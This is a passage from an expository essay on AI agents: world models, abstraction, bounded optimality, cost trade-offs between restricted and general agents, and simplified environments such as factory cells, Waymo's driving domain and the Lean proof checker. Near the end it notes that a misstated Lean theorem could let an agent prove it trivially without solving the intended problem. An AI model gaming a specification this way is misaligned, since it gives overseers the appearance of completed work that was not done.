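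If a one-metre broomstick is balanced on its end, any small tilt doubles about every 0.18 seconds, so a tilt of a tenth of a degree becomes ten degrees in 1.2 seconds. To stand untouched for a minute, the stick would have to start within about one part in $10^{100}$ of perfectly upright. Yet a child can balance one on an open hand for that long by watching it and moving the hand. A robot that checked the stick 50 times a second would see the tilt grow by only about 8% between checks, which it could easily correct. The robot needs to predict only a fraction of a second ahead, however long the stick has to stay up.

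Looking again helps less when the agent has to commit early. The captain of a container ship may have to choose a route across the Pacific a week before meeting a storm, and a warehouse manager has to order stock before customers ask for it. Such agents need to predict far ahead, but usually only coarsely. The captain needs to know roughly where the storm will be, not the speed of each gust.

### Ignoring what doesn't change the best action

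An abstraction is a simplified description that keeps only the details a task needs. For an agent, one precise way to define "needs" is that the abstraction must preserve the best action. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the highest total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. An abstraction puts states into groups, and it preserves the best action if every group $g$ has some action $a$ for which

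$$Q(s,a) = \max_b Q(s,b) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in } g.$$

An agent that knows only which group it is in can then do as well as one that knows the exact state.

Suppose a warehouse robot's state consists of the distance to the nearest obstacle in centimetres (1,000 possible values), the battery's charge as a percentage (100), the colour of the box it is carrying (10) and the air temperature (50). That makes 50 million states. Suppose also that its best action is always one of these three:

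| Distance to obstacle | Battery | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Under one metre | Any charge | Brake |
| One metre or more | Under 20% | Go and recharge |
| One metre or more | 20% or more | Drive on |

Three groups are enough, so the robot needs less than 2 bits of information about its state instead of nearly 26. It can ignore colour and temperature, and needs only a rough idea of the rest.

The three groups are enough to choose an action but not to predict what comes next. A robot that knows only that it should drive on can't tell whether it will have to recharge in five minutes or five hours, because the abstraction has discarded the exact charge. Before the robot could ignore such details, someone or something also had to understand the environment well enough to find the right groups. An engineer may have worked out the one-metre rule from the robot's speed and brakes, or the robot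 may have learned it from many collisions.

The grouping can also stop working when the environment or the task changes. If a wet floor doubles the stopping distance, a robot 1.5 metres from an obstacle should brake when the floor is wet but keep driving when it is dry, so the two situations no longer belong in the same group. The designer can add a moisture sensor, or make the robot always brake at two metres and accept that it will be slower. If the owner asks the robot to sort boxes by colour, colour matters as well as distance.

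### The ant and the typist

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, made a similar point in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) with the example of an ant crossing a beach. The ant's winding path would be hard to describe, but the ant may only be heading roughly home and turning aside whenever it meets a pebble or a steep slope. Most of the path's complexity comes from the beach. Simon suggested that the apparent complexity of people's behaviour also largely reflects their environment.

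The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further in 1991, arguing that intelligent machines could do without internal representations because the world is its own best model. A robot can look to see where a wall is. This works for anything in view, but even an ant needs to know about things it can't see. Desert ants keep track of how far they have walked from the nest, apparently with a kind of step counter. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf glued stilts to the legs of ants that had already walked out to a feeder. On the way back, the ants took longer strides and walked about 50% too far. Their model of the world seems to have contained little more than the distance and direction home.

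Human behaviour also seems to use very little of the available detail. Zheng and Meister estimate its information rate at about 10 bits per second. In one of their examples, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, so at most one bit in a hundred million can affect what the person does at that moment.

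This limits how much people can express in their actions, but not how much they must know to choose them. A chess player with 30 legal moves conveys about 5 bits by making one, but may need years of study to find the right one. The typist similarly draws on knowledge of a language, a subject and a reader. So a low rate of behaviour is compatible with a large model of the world. It mainly shows that the model doesn't have to process everything the senses deliver.

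*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an agent's choices reveal about its world when it pursues only one goal. The paper considers an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, and an observer who initially thinks every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. The observer gains exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment by learning which policy is best for the goal.

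Learning the best policy for the office robot that fetches mail and coffee, with 400 states and seven actions, gives about 1,120 bits of information about its environment. A full model of the same environment has more than 1.1 million independent probabilities, so the policy contains only a small part of what there is to know. The 1,120-bit figure assumes complete ignorance, under which every policy is equally likely to be the best. Real environments have structure, and someone who already knew about it would generally learn a different amount from the policy.

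### Agents with many goals

The result changes for an agent that can pursue many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such an agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it one. By a world model they mean an estimate, accurate to within some error, of the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Their theorem has four conditions:

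- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can see the complete state.
- The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent's choices involve no randomness.
- For every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, $n$, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

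Their proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a robot's gripper lifts a box successfully 70% of the time, and an observer who doesn't know this gives the robot a choice. It can press the left button and then aim for at most 60 successes in 100 lifts, or press the right button and aim for more than 60. A competent robot presses the right button, since more than 60 successes are likely. The observer then raises the threshold one step at a time. At around 70 the robot switches to the left button, and the observer learns that the gripper works about 70% of the time. By repeating this for every state, action and possible result, the observer can recover the whole model without looking inside the robot.

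If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ is the observer's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the gripper and a perfect agent with goals of depth 101, the estimate is within 6.5 percentage points of the true value. If the agent succeeds only half as often as a perfect one, the estimate is within 9.2 points. At depth 10,001, both margins are a tenth as large. An agent that is good at long tasks therefore has to know its environment quite precisely, even if it often fails.

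Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet their assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the environment's transition probabilities with a small average error, as long as the agent did well on average at long goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals are all one step away. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect at reaching them even though its choices don't let us infer useful bounds on any transition probability. This fits the ant and the thermostat, which mostly react to their immediate surroundings.

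Harwood and colleagues fairly criticize the goals in the theorem as unnatural. Hardly anyone wants a robot to lift a box at most 60 times out of 100. Setting such a goal is close to asking directly how reliable the gripper is, so it isn't surprising that a robot must know the answer to handle all such goals well. Richens and colleagues also point out that the information is present in the agent's policy, which doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

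### How much the model has to cover

In its original form, the theorem requires an agent to model its whole environment. The goals involve every state and every action, so an observer can recover every transition. Richens and colleagues infer that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Together with the counting argument, this seems to suggest that a fully general agent could never exist inside the world.

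But the theorem doesn't fix how detailed the states have to be. If a robot's goals concern only whether a box is on the shelf, on the floor or in its gripper, those three possibilities can serve as the states, as long as they determine the chances of what happens next. The robot then needs to know how often its grip fails, but not how each molecule of cardboard moves. An agent needs a complete model of the world only if its goals refer to everything in it, and no agent inside the world could represent all of those goals.

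*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this dependence on goals explicit. Its version of the theorem requires good performance only on average over a set of tasks, and it allows agents to make random choices. It also covers agents that can't see the complete state, which must remember enough to tell apart any histories that call for clearly different bets. But no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must notice a difference that none of its tasks test, such as a difference in colour for a robot that never has to sort by colour.

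*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also extends the result to hidden states. The goals still refer to the real state, so an agent could achieve one without ever knowing it had. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the hidden world at all. If every state looked the same, for example, it would have nothing to learn. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if speed counted as well as success, since the proof gives the agent unlimited time to wander until it reaches the right state.

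In practice, a partial model can even work better than a full one. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, used a language model to predict what would happen when a simulated robot arm moved blocks on a table. The partial version first identified which actions were currently possible, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, and made predictions only for those. It earned higher rewards than a version that made predictions for every action. It had fewer branches to search and avoided some of the mistakes language models make about nonsensical actions.

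An agent can fail by leaving out the wrong things. When Khetarpal and colleagues gave a planner a perfect simulator but a faulty list of possible actions, it often failed badly because it never considered the moves it needed. A world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) accepts, but it does have to capture the ones the agent needs.

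Rare events are the hardest to judge. Suppose the gripper has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crushing the box. For a perfect agent with goals of depth 101, Richens and colleagues' formula allows an error of 0.45 percentage points, more than four times the true probability. The agent could therefore do well without knowing that boxes ever break, but over 10,000 lifts it would crush about ten boxes. At depth 10,001 the permitted error falls to 0.045 points, less than half the true probability, and the agent can no longer treat the risk as zero. A robot can therefore pass every short test and still lack the part of the model that matters most over a year of work.

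## When is it worth building an agent for a harder environment?

A gripper that crushes one box in a thousand may be good enough for a warehouse full of cushions but not for one full of vaccines. The owner could buy a robot that crushes fewer boxes, but it would need better sensors, more training data and probably a faster computer. Whether the upgrade is worth the money depends mostly on how much a crushed box costs.

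The claim that designers do better to build agents for environments those agents can handle is really about costs like these. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent needs more computation, data and design effort to do well in harder environments.
2. Much of the value that agents can produce lies in easier environments.
3. A designer's resources are limited, so anything spent on hard cases is unavailable for other purposes.
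4. Therefore, a designer should restrict the agent to the easier environments.

In 1987, Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman suggested that designers limit the environment's complexity until a program can work out the best action in time, according to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995). Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued strongly against this in 1991, partly because they thought such restrictions would leave general-purpose systems too limited for general use.

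The first premise is usually true, although the hardness theorems for decision problems cover only worst cases, so they can't be used to predict what a particular agent will cost. Comparing language models of different sizes gives a more direct estimate. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that most software agents use language models for a few repetitive tasks, and that small models can do these well enough. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper, repeats the earlier paper's estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

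The same work gives the second premise some support. It estimates that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls that three open agent frameworks make to large ones. If a large model costs 20 times as much per call as a small one, switching that many calls would save 38% to 67% of the total cost. These are estimates from a paper written to promote small models, and nobody measured the savings. In a measured result from *Exstill*, a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to choose among more than 10,000 software tools, beat a model with 402 billion on a standard test.

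Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The easy cases may contain most of the value, but the harder ones could still be valuable enough to justify building an agent for them.

### The break-even point

Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, writes the comparison as

$$V(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi),$$

where $U$ measures how well program $\pi$ does its task and $C$ is the cost of running it.

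Suppose a restricted agent succeeds in 90% of cases at a cost of 1 per case, and a general agent succeeds in 99% at a cost of 20. If a success is worth $v$ and a failure is worth nothing, the general agent is better when

$$0.99v - 20 > 0.90v - 1, \quad\text{or}\quad v > \frac{19}{0.09} \approx 211.$$

A company that earns 50 from each success should use the restricted agent, which makes a profit of 44 per case, compared with 29.5 for the general agent. If a success is worth 300, the general agent is slightly better, with a profit of 277 per case compared with 269.

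The answer can change when failures do damage. If each failure loses an amount $L$, the general agent is better when $v + L$ is more than 211. For example, if a success is worth 50 and a failure loses 300, the general agent makes 26.5 per case and the restricted one makes 14. So a warehouse might accept a clumsy robot for moving cushions but not vaccines, even if it earns the same fee for both.

Sometimes an agent can try again after a failure. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) rates language models by the expected cost of one correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. By this measure the restricted agent costs $1/0.9$, or about 1.1, and the general one about 20.2, so the restricted agent is the better choice however much a success is worth. But this assumes that someone can recognise a wrong answer, that wrong answers do no harm, and that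 each attempt has an independent chance of success. If the restricted agent always fails on the same 10% of problems, retrying them wastes money.

Erol and colleagues compared ten models released between mid-2024 and early 2025, assuming that users could hire a human expert whenever that was cheaper. For adding two-digit numbers, the expected cost with o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, was about 400 times the cost with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. For problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the expected cost was $15.33 with the small model and $2.03 with o3-mini, another reasoning model. The small model presumably failed so often that most of the money would have gone to the expert.

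They also found that the lowest cost of solving hard mathematical problems halved every few months during that period. Falling prices move the break-even point. If the general agent in the example cost 10 instead of 20, it would be worth using whenever success was worth more than 100.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian take the machine as given and look for the best program it can run. A perfectly rational agent would always choose the action with the highest expected value, given what it has observed. But working out that action takes time, and the environment can change in the meantime. Their example is a chess program that is certain to find the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

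Their alternative is bounded optimality. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ a class of environments in which each environment $E$ has probability $p(E)$. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(l, M, E),$$

where $V(l, M, E)$ is the score that program $l$ earns when it runs on $M$ in $E$. In words, no other program would do better on average on that machine in those environments. The score includes the effects of any delay, so a brilliant answer that arrives too late counts as a failure.

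Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always possible to meet. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, though that number has about 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best expected result in tournament chess, even if nobody knows which.

Russell and Subramanian apply the idea to a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. We can show how the best program depends on the environment by treating three decision rules from another of their examples as postcode readers. Reader A takes 2 seconds and is right 20% of the time, B takes 5 seconds and is right 50% of the time, and C takes 7 seconds and is right 70% of the time.

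| Time until the next letter | Best choice | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | A | 20% |
| 6 seconds | B | 50% |
| 8 seconds | C | 70% |
| Random, anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds | B | 25% |

With random arrivals, C finishes in time for only 30% of letters and sorts 21% correctly, so the most accurate reader is no longer the best. Running A and then B does exactly as well as running B alone. In a larger simulation with 40 neural networks, the best sequence of networks beat the best single network on the same hardware by about 7% when letters arrived about every ten seconds. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

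The program that is best for a given set of environments does at least as well across that set as any other program on the same machine. This favours a specialised program if the set is a single class and a more general one if it is a wide mix, so the designer can't use bounded optimality to choose the set. If the designer includes the hard environments, weighted by their true probability and value, the best program will already neglect them wherever the machine's time is better spent on something else.

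The definition leaves out the effort of finding the program. The best program for a wide class of environments may take years to develop, while a good one for a narrow class takes a week. This development effort is a better reason to restrict an agent than hardware limits are.

### A score that covers every environment

Legg and Hutter's score in *Universal Intelligence* avoids the choice of a class by covering every computable environment. In symbols, an agent $\pi$ scores

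$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is its expected total reward in environment $\mu$ and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's description length.

Specialized agents do badly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would get a very low score because it can play only chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation, usually repeats the best one, and occasionally tries one at random. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

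Simple environments dominate the score, but they aren't always easy, so the score doesn't necessarily support the premise that much of the value lies in easy environments. Suppose an environment multiplies two random 500-digit primes, shows the agent the product and rewards it for finding the factors. A few lines of code describe this environment, yet no known method could find the factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

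Conversely, Legg and Hutter imagine a complex world that is easy because it gives the agent the maximum reward whatever it does. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. But they weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because they want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations of what they observe.

The weights also depend on which universal computer is used to measure description lengths, a choice that *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls "highly nontrivial". If switching computers adds 100 bits to an environment's description, that environment's weight falls by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Legg and Hutter expect the effect on very capable agents to be small if the computer is simple.

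An environment's description length is a poor guide to the value of building an agent for it. Fraud matters just as much to a bank when its customers take many bits to describe. The designers of a fraud-detection agent need to know how often each kind of fraud occurs and how much money the bank loses to it.

### Counting time as well as length

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that people wouldn't normally call an algorithm simple if it is short but takes an enormous time to run. They suggest replacing $K$ with a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) gives as

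$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\text{length}(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

In Levin's measure of complexity, doubling a program's running time adds one bit, the same as making the program one bit longer. For an environment that responds repeatedly, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) uses the longest response time. A response that takes a trillion steps therefore adds about 40 bits and makes the environment's weight a trillion times smaller. Unlike $K$, Levin's measure is computable, because a program can search through short, fast programs first and stop once no remaining one could give a lower value.

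José Hernández-Orallo has already used Levin's measure to develop a usable test, the C-Test, in which people or programs continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14. Legg and Hutter report that people's results on the test were intuitively reasonable, but they object that the agent only makes predictions and cannot act.

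Levin's measure reduces the weight of environments that are slow to run. It barely reduces the weight of the factoring environment, because multiplying two primes takes a tiny fraction of a second. The agent has to do all the hard computation, and the measure doesn't count the agent's computing time.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) limits the agent instead. They point out that AIXI, which has the highest possible universal intelligence, would compute forever and never act. Their first remedy, which combines the two earlier ideas, is to look for the program that does best across a universal mixture of environments while using at most a fixed number of steps per action and a fixed amount of memory.

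Their second remedy has the environment itself run the agent. The designer chooses only a starting program $\pi_1$ of at most $l$ bits, and the value of what has happened before step $t$ is

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\pi_t$ is what the program has become by step $t$, and $\rho$ is the probability that the environment turns it into $\pi_t$. The function $u$ measures how good the history is so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value. The formula needs no separate limit on computing time, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets.

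In one of their examples, the agent is a square of cells in the Game of Life and scores a point for every step that a particular pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. If one will arrive at step 500, a program that takes until step 600 to work out how to avoid it does no better than one that never tried.

This measure properly accounts for slow thinking, but the designer still has to supply $\rho$, the probabilities of different environments. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal mixture adjusted for what people already know about the world. They also show that no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment. If environments can contain the agent's code, then for any agent there is an environment that rewards every agent except that one, so every designer has to decide which environments matter.

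### Limited machines and limited people

Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence shouldn't mention limited resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They still consider efficiency a key goal of AI research.

Pei Wang takes the opposite view in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He defines an intelligent system as one that can work with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite memory and speed, and new tasks may arrive at any moment with any deadline. He argues that limited and unlimited systems work in fundamentally different ways, and that giving a limited system more resources doesn't necessarily make it more like an unlimited one.

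By Wang's definition, an agent whose designer has restricted it to problems it can fully solve isn't intelligent, because it has enough knowledge and resources for its goals. He considers this ordinary computing, but doesn't think it inferior. The disagreement is partly about what "intelligent" means, and a warehouse owner can ignore it. It matters more to people who want to build agents that can cope with the unexpected, since the resource-based argument may lead them to avoid the problem they want to solve.

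People are limited agents in a hard environment. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply bounded optimality to people by asking which mental strategy would work best for a brain with limited time and computing power. This can explain some apparent mistakes, such as anchoring, where people's estimates tend to stay too close to a number they have just heard. If someone adjusts from that number in small steps, and each step takes effort, it makes sense to stop before reaching the most accurate answer.

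According to the tractable cognition thesis, which the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij defended in 2008, human mental abilities must be ones that a brain can compute in a realistic amount of time. If so, people can't always find the exact best plan when some information is hidden, unless the problems they face are much easier than the worst cases. They must either rely on special features of their problems or accept approximate answers.

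This suggests that a designer could also build an agent that uses few resources and handles a hard environment roughly, as people do, instead of one that handles an easy environment well. The resource-based argument leaves out this possibility. One such strategy is to take the first option that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. Icard also describes a "less is more" effect, in which simple rules of thumb sometimes predict better than complicated methods that use more information.

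Icard discusses a serious objection to all theories of this kind, which is that finding the best strategy for a limited agent is often as hard as the original task. This appears to be a problem for evolution as well as for individuals. He replies that resource rationality is a standard for judging agents from outside, and doesn't require them to calculate the best strategy themselves. That is a fair defence of the standard, but a designer still has to find an actual program and will usually have to settle for one that is good enough.

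### When the designer doesn't know what the agent will face

The restricted agent's 90% success rate assumes that the designer knows which cases will come up. If 20% of them are of a kind nobody planned for, and the restricted agent fails on all of these, its success rate falls to 72%. If the general agent still succeeds 99% of the time, it is then worth using whenever a success is worth more than about 70, instead of 211. Competitors can also make cases harder after the design is finished, while an owner can sometimes change the setting to keep unfamiliar cases out.

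Russell and Subramanian show that a designer who doesn't know how much time the agent will get for each decision can compensate by using a machine four times as fast. The agent runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best one for two seconds, then four, then eight, and gives the best answer it has when time runs out. If the real deadline is $D$ seconds, the first program designed for at least $D$ seconds has a deadline of less than $2D$. That program and all the earlier ones together take less than $4D$ seconds, so a machine four times as fast finishes them all within $D$ seconds.

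With the three postcode readers, the agent would run nothing in the first round, then A, then A again, then C. It would have C's answer after 11 seconds on the original machine and after 2.75 seconds on the faster one. A designer who knew that deadlines were random and ran A and then B on the original machine would wait 7 seconds for B's answer, which is less accurate than C's. The faster computer makes up for not knowing the deadlines, but it wouldn't help with letters in an alphabet that none of the readers had learned.

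An agent can also learn when to make a new decision. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, modified a deep Q-network that played Atari games. The standard version makes 12 decisions per second of play. The new version could repeat an action for up to eight times as long before deciding again, and it lost a little reward for every decision. It learned to make 3.6 decisions per second on average, and the rate varied both between games and within each game.

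The version that decided less often scored higher than the standard version in 75% of 46 games. Its scores ranged from 30% worse to 487% better. Both versions made 40 million decisions in training, so the one that decided less often saw more of each game, which might have helped it. But the games where it saved the most computation weren't generally the ones where it improved most, and retraining the standard version at a slower fixed rate didn't match its results. The experiment suggests that designers don't always have to choose in advance how much computation to use on a task, at least when the agent can practise the task millions of times.

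### One general agent or many special ones

A restricted agent may cost little to run, but developing it also costs money. Suppose a restricted agent costs 1,000 to develop and 1 per task, while a company can hire a ready-made general agent for 20 per task. The restricted agent is cheaper overall if the company has at least 53 tasks of the same kind.

A company with 100,000 tasks of one kind would spend 101,000 on the special agent and 2 million on the general one. A company with 10,000 kinds of task, each of which comes up ten times, has the same number of tasks but would spend 10.1 million on special agents, five times as much as on the general one. The resource-based argument is therefore much stronger for repetitive work than for varied work.

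A larger model can also cost less to run than a smaller one. *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) compares large models to factory machines that cost a lot to set up but little to operate. A small model costs less to set up, but it may need many calls to match a large model's single answer. With enough calls, a model with one billion parameters can beat one with eight billion on a standard mathematics test. Specialized models can also share the cost of initial training, because developers often train one model on a broad range of text and then adapt copies to particular jobs.

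Designers can also combine the two kinds of agent, as *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* recommends for systems that sometimes need general conversation. In the break-even example, suppose the restricted agent tries every case and the general agent then tries the 10% that the restricted agent fails. The average cost is $1 + 0.1 \times 20 = 3$. If the general agent solves nine-tenths of these remaining cases, the combination succeeds 99% of the time, as often as the general agent alone, for less than a sixth of the cost. The combination is better than the restricted agent alone whenever a success is worth more than about 22.

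This depends on noticing the failures. If half of them go unnoticed, the combination succeeds 94.5% of the time at an average cost of 2. The restricted agent alone is still best when a success is worth less than about 22, the combination is best between 22 and 400, and using the general agent for every case is best above 400.

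## How are environments made simpler for agents, and can agents stay in them?

An owner can often raise an agent's success rate by changing the place where it works rather than the agent itself. For example, a warehouse owner can put markers on the floor.

*Designing Agents* describes two strategies for building agents. In the first, designers simplify the environment and build agents, such as factory robots, that do sophisticated work in it. In the second, they put simple agents into natural environments, where insects survive with very little reasoning, and add reasoning as the tasks get harder. In *Dimensions of Complexity of Intelligent Agents*, Poole and Mackworth write that for much of its history, AI research has advanced by making simplifying assumptions about either the agents' representations or their environments.

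People often combine the two strategies. The first Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that iRobot released in 2002, had no map of the room. It drove in spirals, followed walls, and turned whenever it bumped into something. It was a simple agent in a natural environment, but many owners learned to pick up socks and cables before switching it on, which simplified the environment too.

### Shaping the world to suit machines

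The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this kind of preparation enveloping. In robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. His best-known example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a closed box in which spinning arms spray hot water, instead of a robot that scrubs plates at a sink. People load and unload the box.

Floridi argues in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014) that people have been enveloping the wider world, or adapting it to suit machines, for decades without quite noticing. For example, a camera would need a lot of training to recognise every brand of soup from its label, whereas a barcode reader needs very little. On this view, machines seem to be getting cleverer partly because their surroundings have become easier for them. Floridi also warns that people may end up adapting to the machines, because people are more flexible.

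Agents can also keep their own surroundings simple. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) argue that a description of an environment should include the conventions and invariants that agents maintain, and they call this richer environment a lifeworld. An invariant is something that stays true throughout the agents' activity. For example, if the cooks in a kitchen always wash a knife after using it and hang it on the same hook, none of them has to search for a knife or check whether it is clean. This makes the kitchen easier to work in than its layout alone would suggest, but only while everyone keeps the habit.

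A designer can also leave the environment unchanged and give the agent an abstraction of it. *Designing Agents* gives the example of a self-driving car whose software classifies everything as a road, another car or something to avoid. This costs much less than rebuilding the streets, but the car might brake hard on a fast road for a plastic bag because it puts the bag in the same category as a concrete block.

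Simple environments also make it easier to prove that an agent will behave well. *Designing Agents* lists three properties that a designer may be able to prove, besides whether the agent can reach its goal: that the agent avoids bad situations (safety), that it never gets stuck (liveness), and that it eventually does everything it should (fairness). Suppose a warehouse floor is divided into squares, and a robot may enter a square only after reserving it. If the dispatch computer never gives two robots the same square at once, the robots can't collide. The proof is short, but it assumes that every robot can stop within its own square. Poole and Mackworth warn that a proof is only as good as the model behind it, and an oil spill could make this assumption false.

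### Factory cells

Suppose a robot arm in a factory cell, a fenced area built around one or more robots, has to pick a car door out of a pile. Three numbers give the door's position and three more give its angles. If each can take 100 values, the door can lie in $100^6$, or a trillion, different ways. If a bracket instead holds each door in exactly the same position and at the same angles, only one possibility is left, and the arm can repeat a recorded movement whenever a sensor detects a door.

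With a fence, the controller also doesn't need to predict where people are about to step, as it would if the arm shared its space with them, because in a typical cell opening the gate cuts the power.

Much of the difficulty has shifted to the person or other machine that must now put the doors in the brackets. Engineers also have to build new brackets and record new movements when the factory switches to a different door. Poole and Mackworth's car-painting robot wouldn't detect a different part, and couldn't handle it if it did. A factory that paints a million identical doors a year can easily afford this setup, but a repair shop can't because every damaged car is different.

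### Driving inside a boundary

A self-driving taxi company can choose where and when its cars drive, even though it can't fence off a city. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a car is designed to handle, which can include particular streets, speeds, kinds of weather and times of day. By the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers in parts of five American metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo makes a detailed map of an area's lanes, kerbs and signals before serving it, so a car has the location of a traffic light before its cameras can see it.

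Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published a study in 2025 of the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver up to January of that year. They estimated how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance on similar streets in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths, although the second figure is uncertain because such crashes are rare.

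If Kusano and colleagues had compared Waymo's cars with the average American driver, some of the difference would have come from the roads, since the cars avoided icy mountain passes and unlit country lanes. They compared driving on similar streets instead, which removes most of this effect. The result is therefore good evidence that the cars drive more safely than people within their boundary, but it is not evidence about how the same software would do in a snowstorm.

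Waymo has also kept expanding where its cars drive, adding freeways in 2025. Restricting where the agent drives lets a company like Waymo start earning money and collecting data before the agent can drive everywhere.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker comes closer to a perfectly closed environment than any street or factory. Lean, one of the most widely used, is a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results.

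For an agent, the state is a list of the facts available and the statements still to prove. An action is a line of proof. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the agent starts with $m = 2a$ and $n = 2b$, and has to find a whole number $c$ for which $m + n = 2c$. The attempt fails if it proposes $c = ab$, but if it proposes $c = a + b$, Lean confirms that $2a + 2b = 2(a + b)$, and the proof is complete.

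This environment is sequential, but it has the easier value on all of Russell and Norvig's other distinctions. Yet it contains some of the hardest problems people have worked on. It helps an agent mainly because mistakes are easy to detect and do no damage, so the agent can fail thousands of times, which a surgeon or a taxi can't. Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in a thousand of working, independently of the others. After 5,000 attempts, the chance that all of them have failed is about 0.7%, and the checker will have rejected every wrong one without taking up anyone's time.

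Automatic checking is just as useful in training, because developers can give a model millions of problems and reward it for every proof that passes, without paying mathematicians to mark the proofs.

Thezvi reports in *AI #196*, an issue of a weekly newsletter about AI, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. It implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes below $x$ is never wrong by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. The first Lean version of the proof had 17.4 million lines. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

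A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 3,000 days to read the first version and about 13 to read the second. Lean can check either version without anyone reading it, so mathematicians could trust the result before anyone understood the whole argument.

People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. This can be difficult because Lean's definitions sometimes differ from ordinary usage. In its natural numbers, which have no negatives, $3 - 5$ equals 0. The statement that $(a - b) + b = a$ for all natural numbers is therefore false, since $(3 - 5) + 5$ equals 5. A similar mistake in stating a harder theorem could make it trivially true, and an agent could then prove it without solving the intended problem. The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving.

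### Tasks with checkable answers

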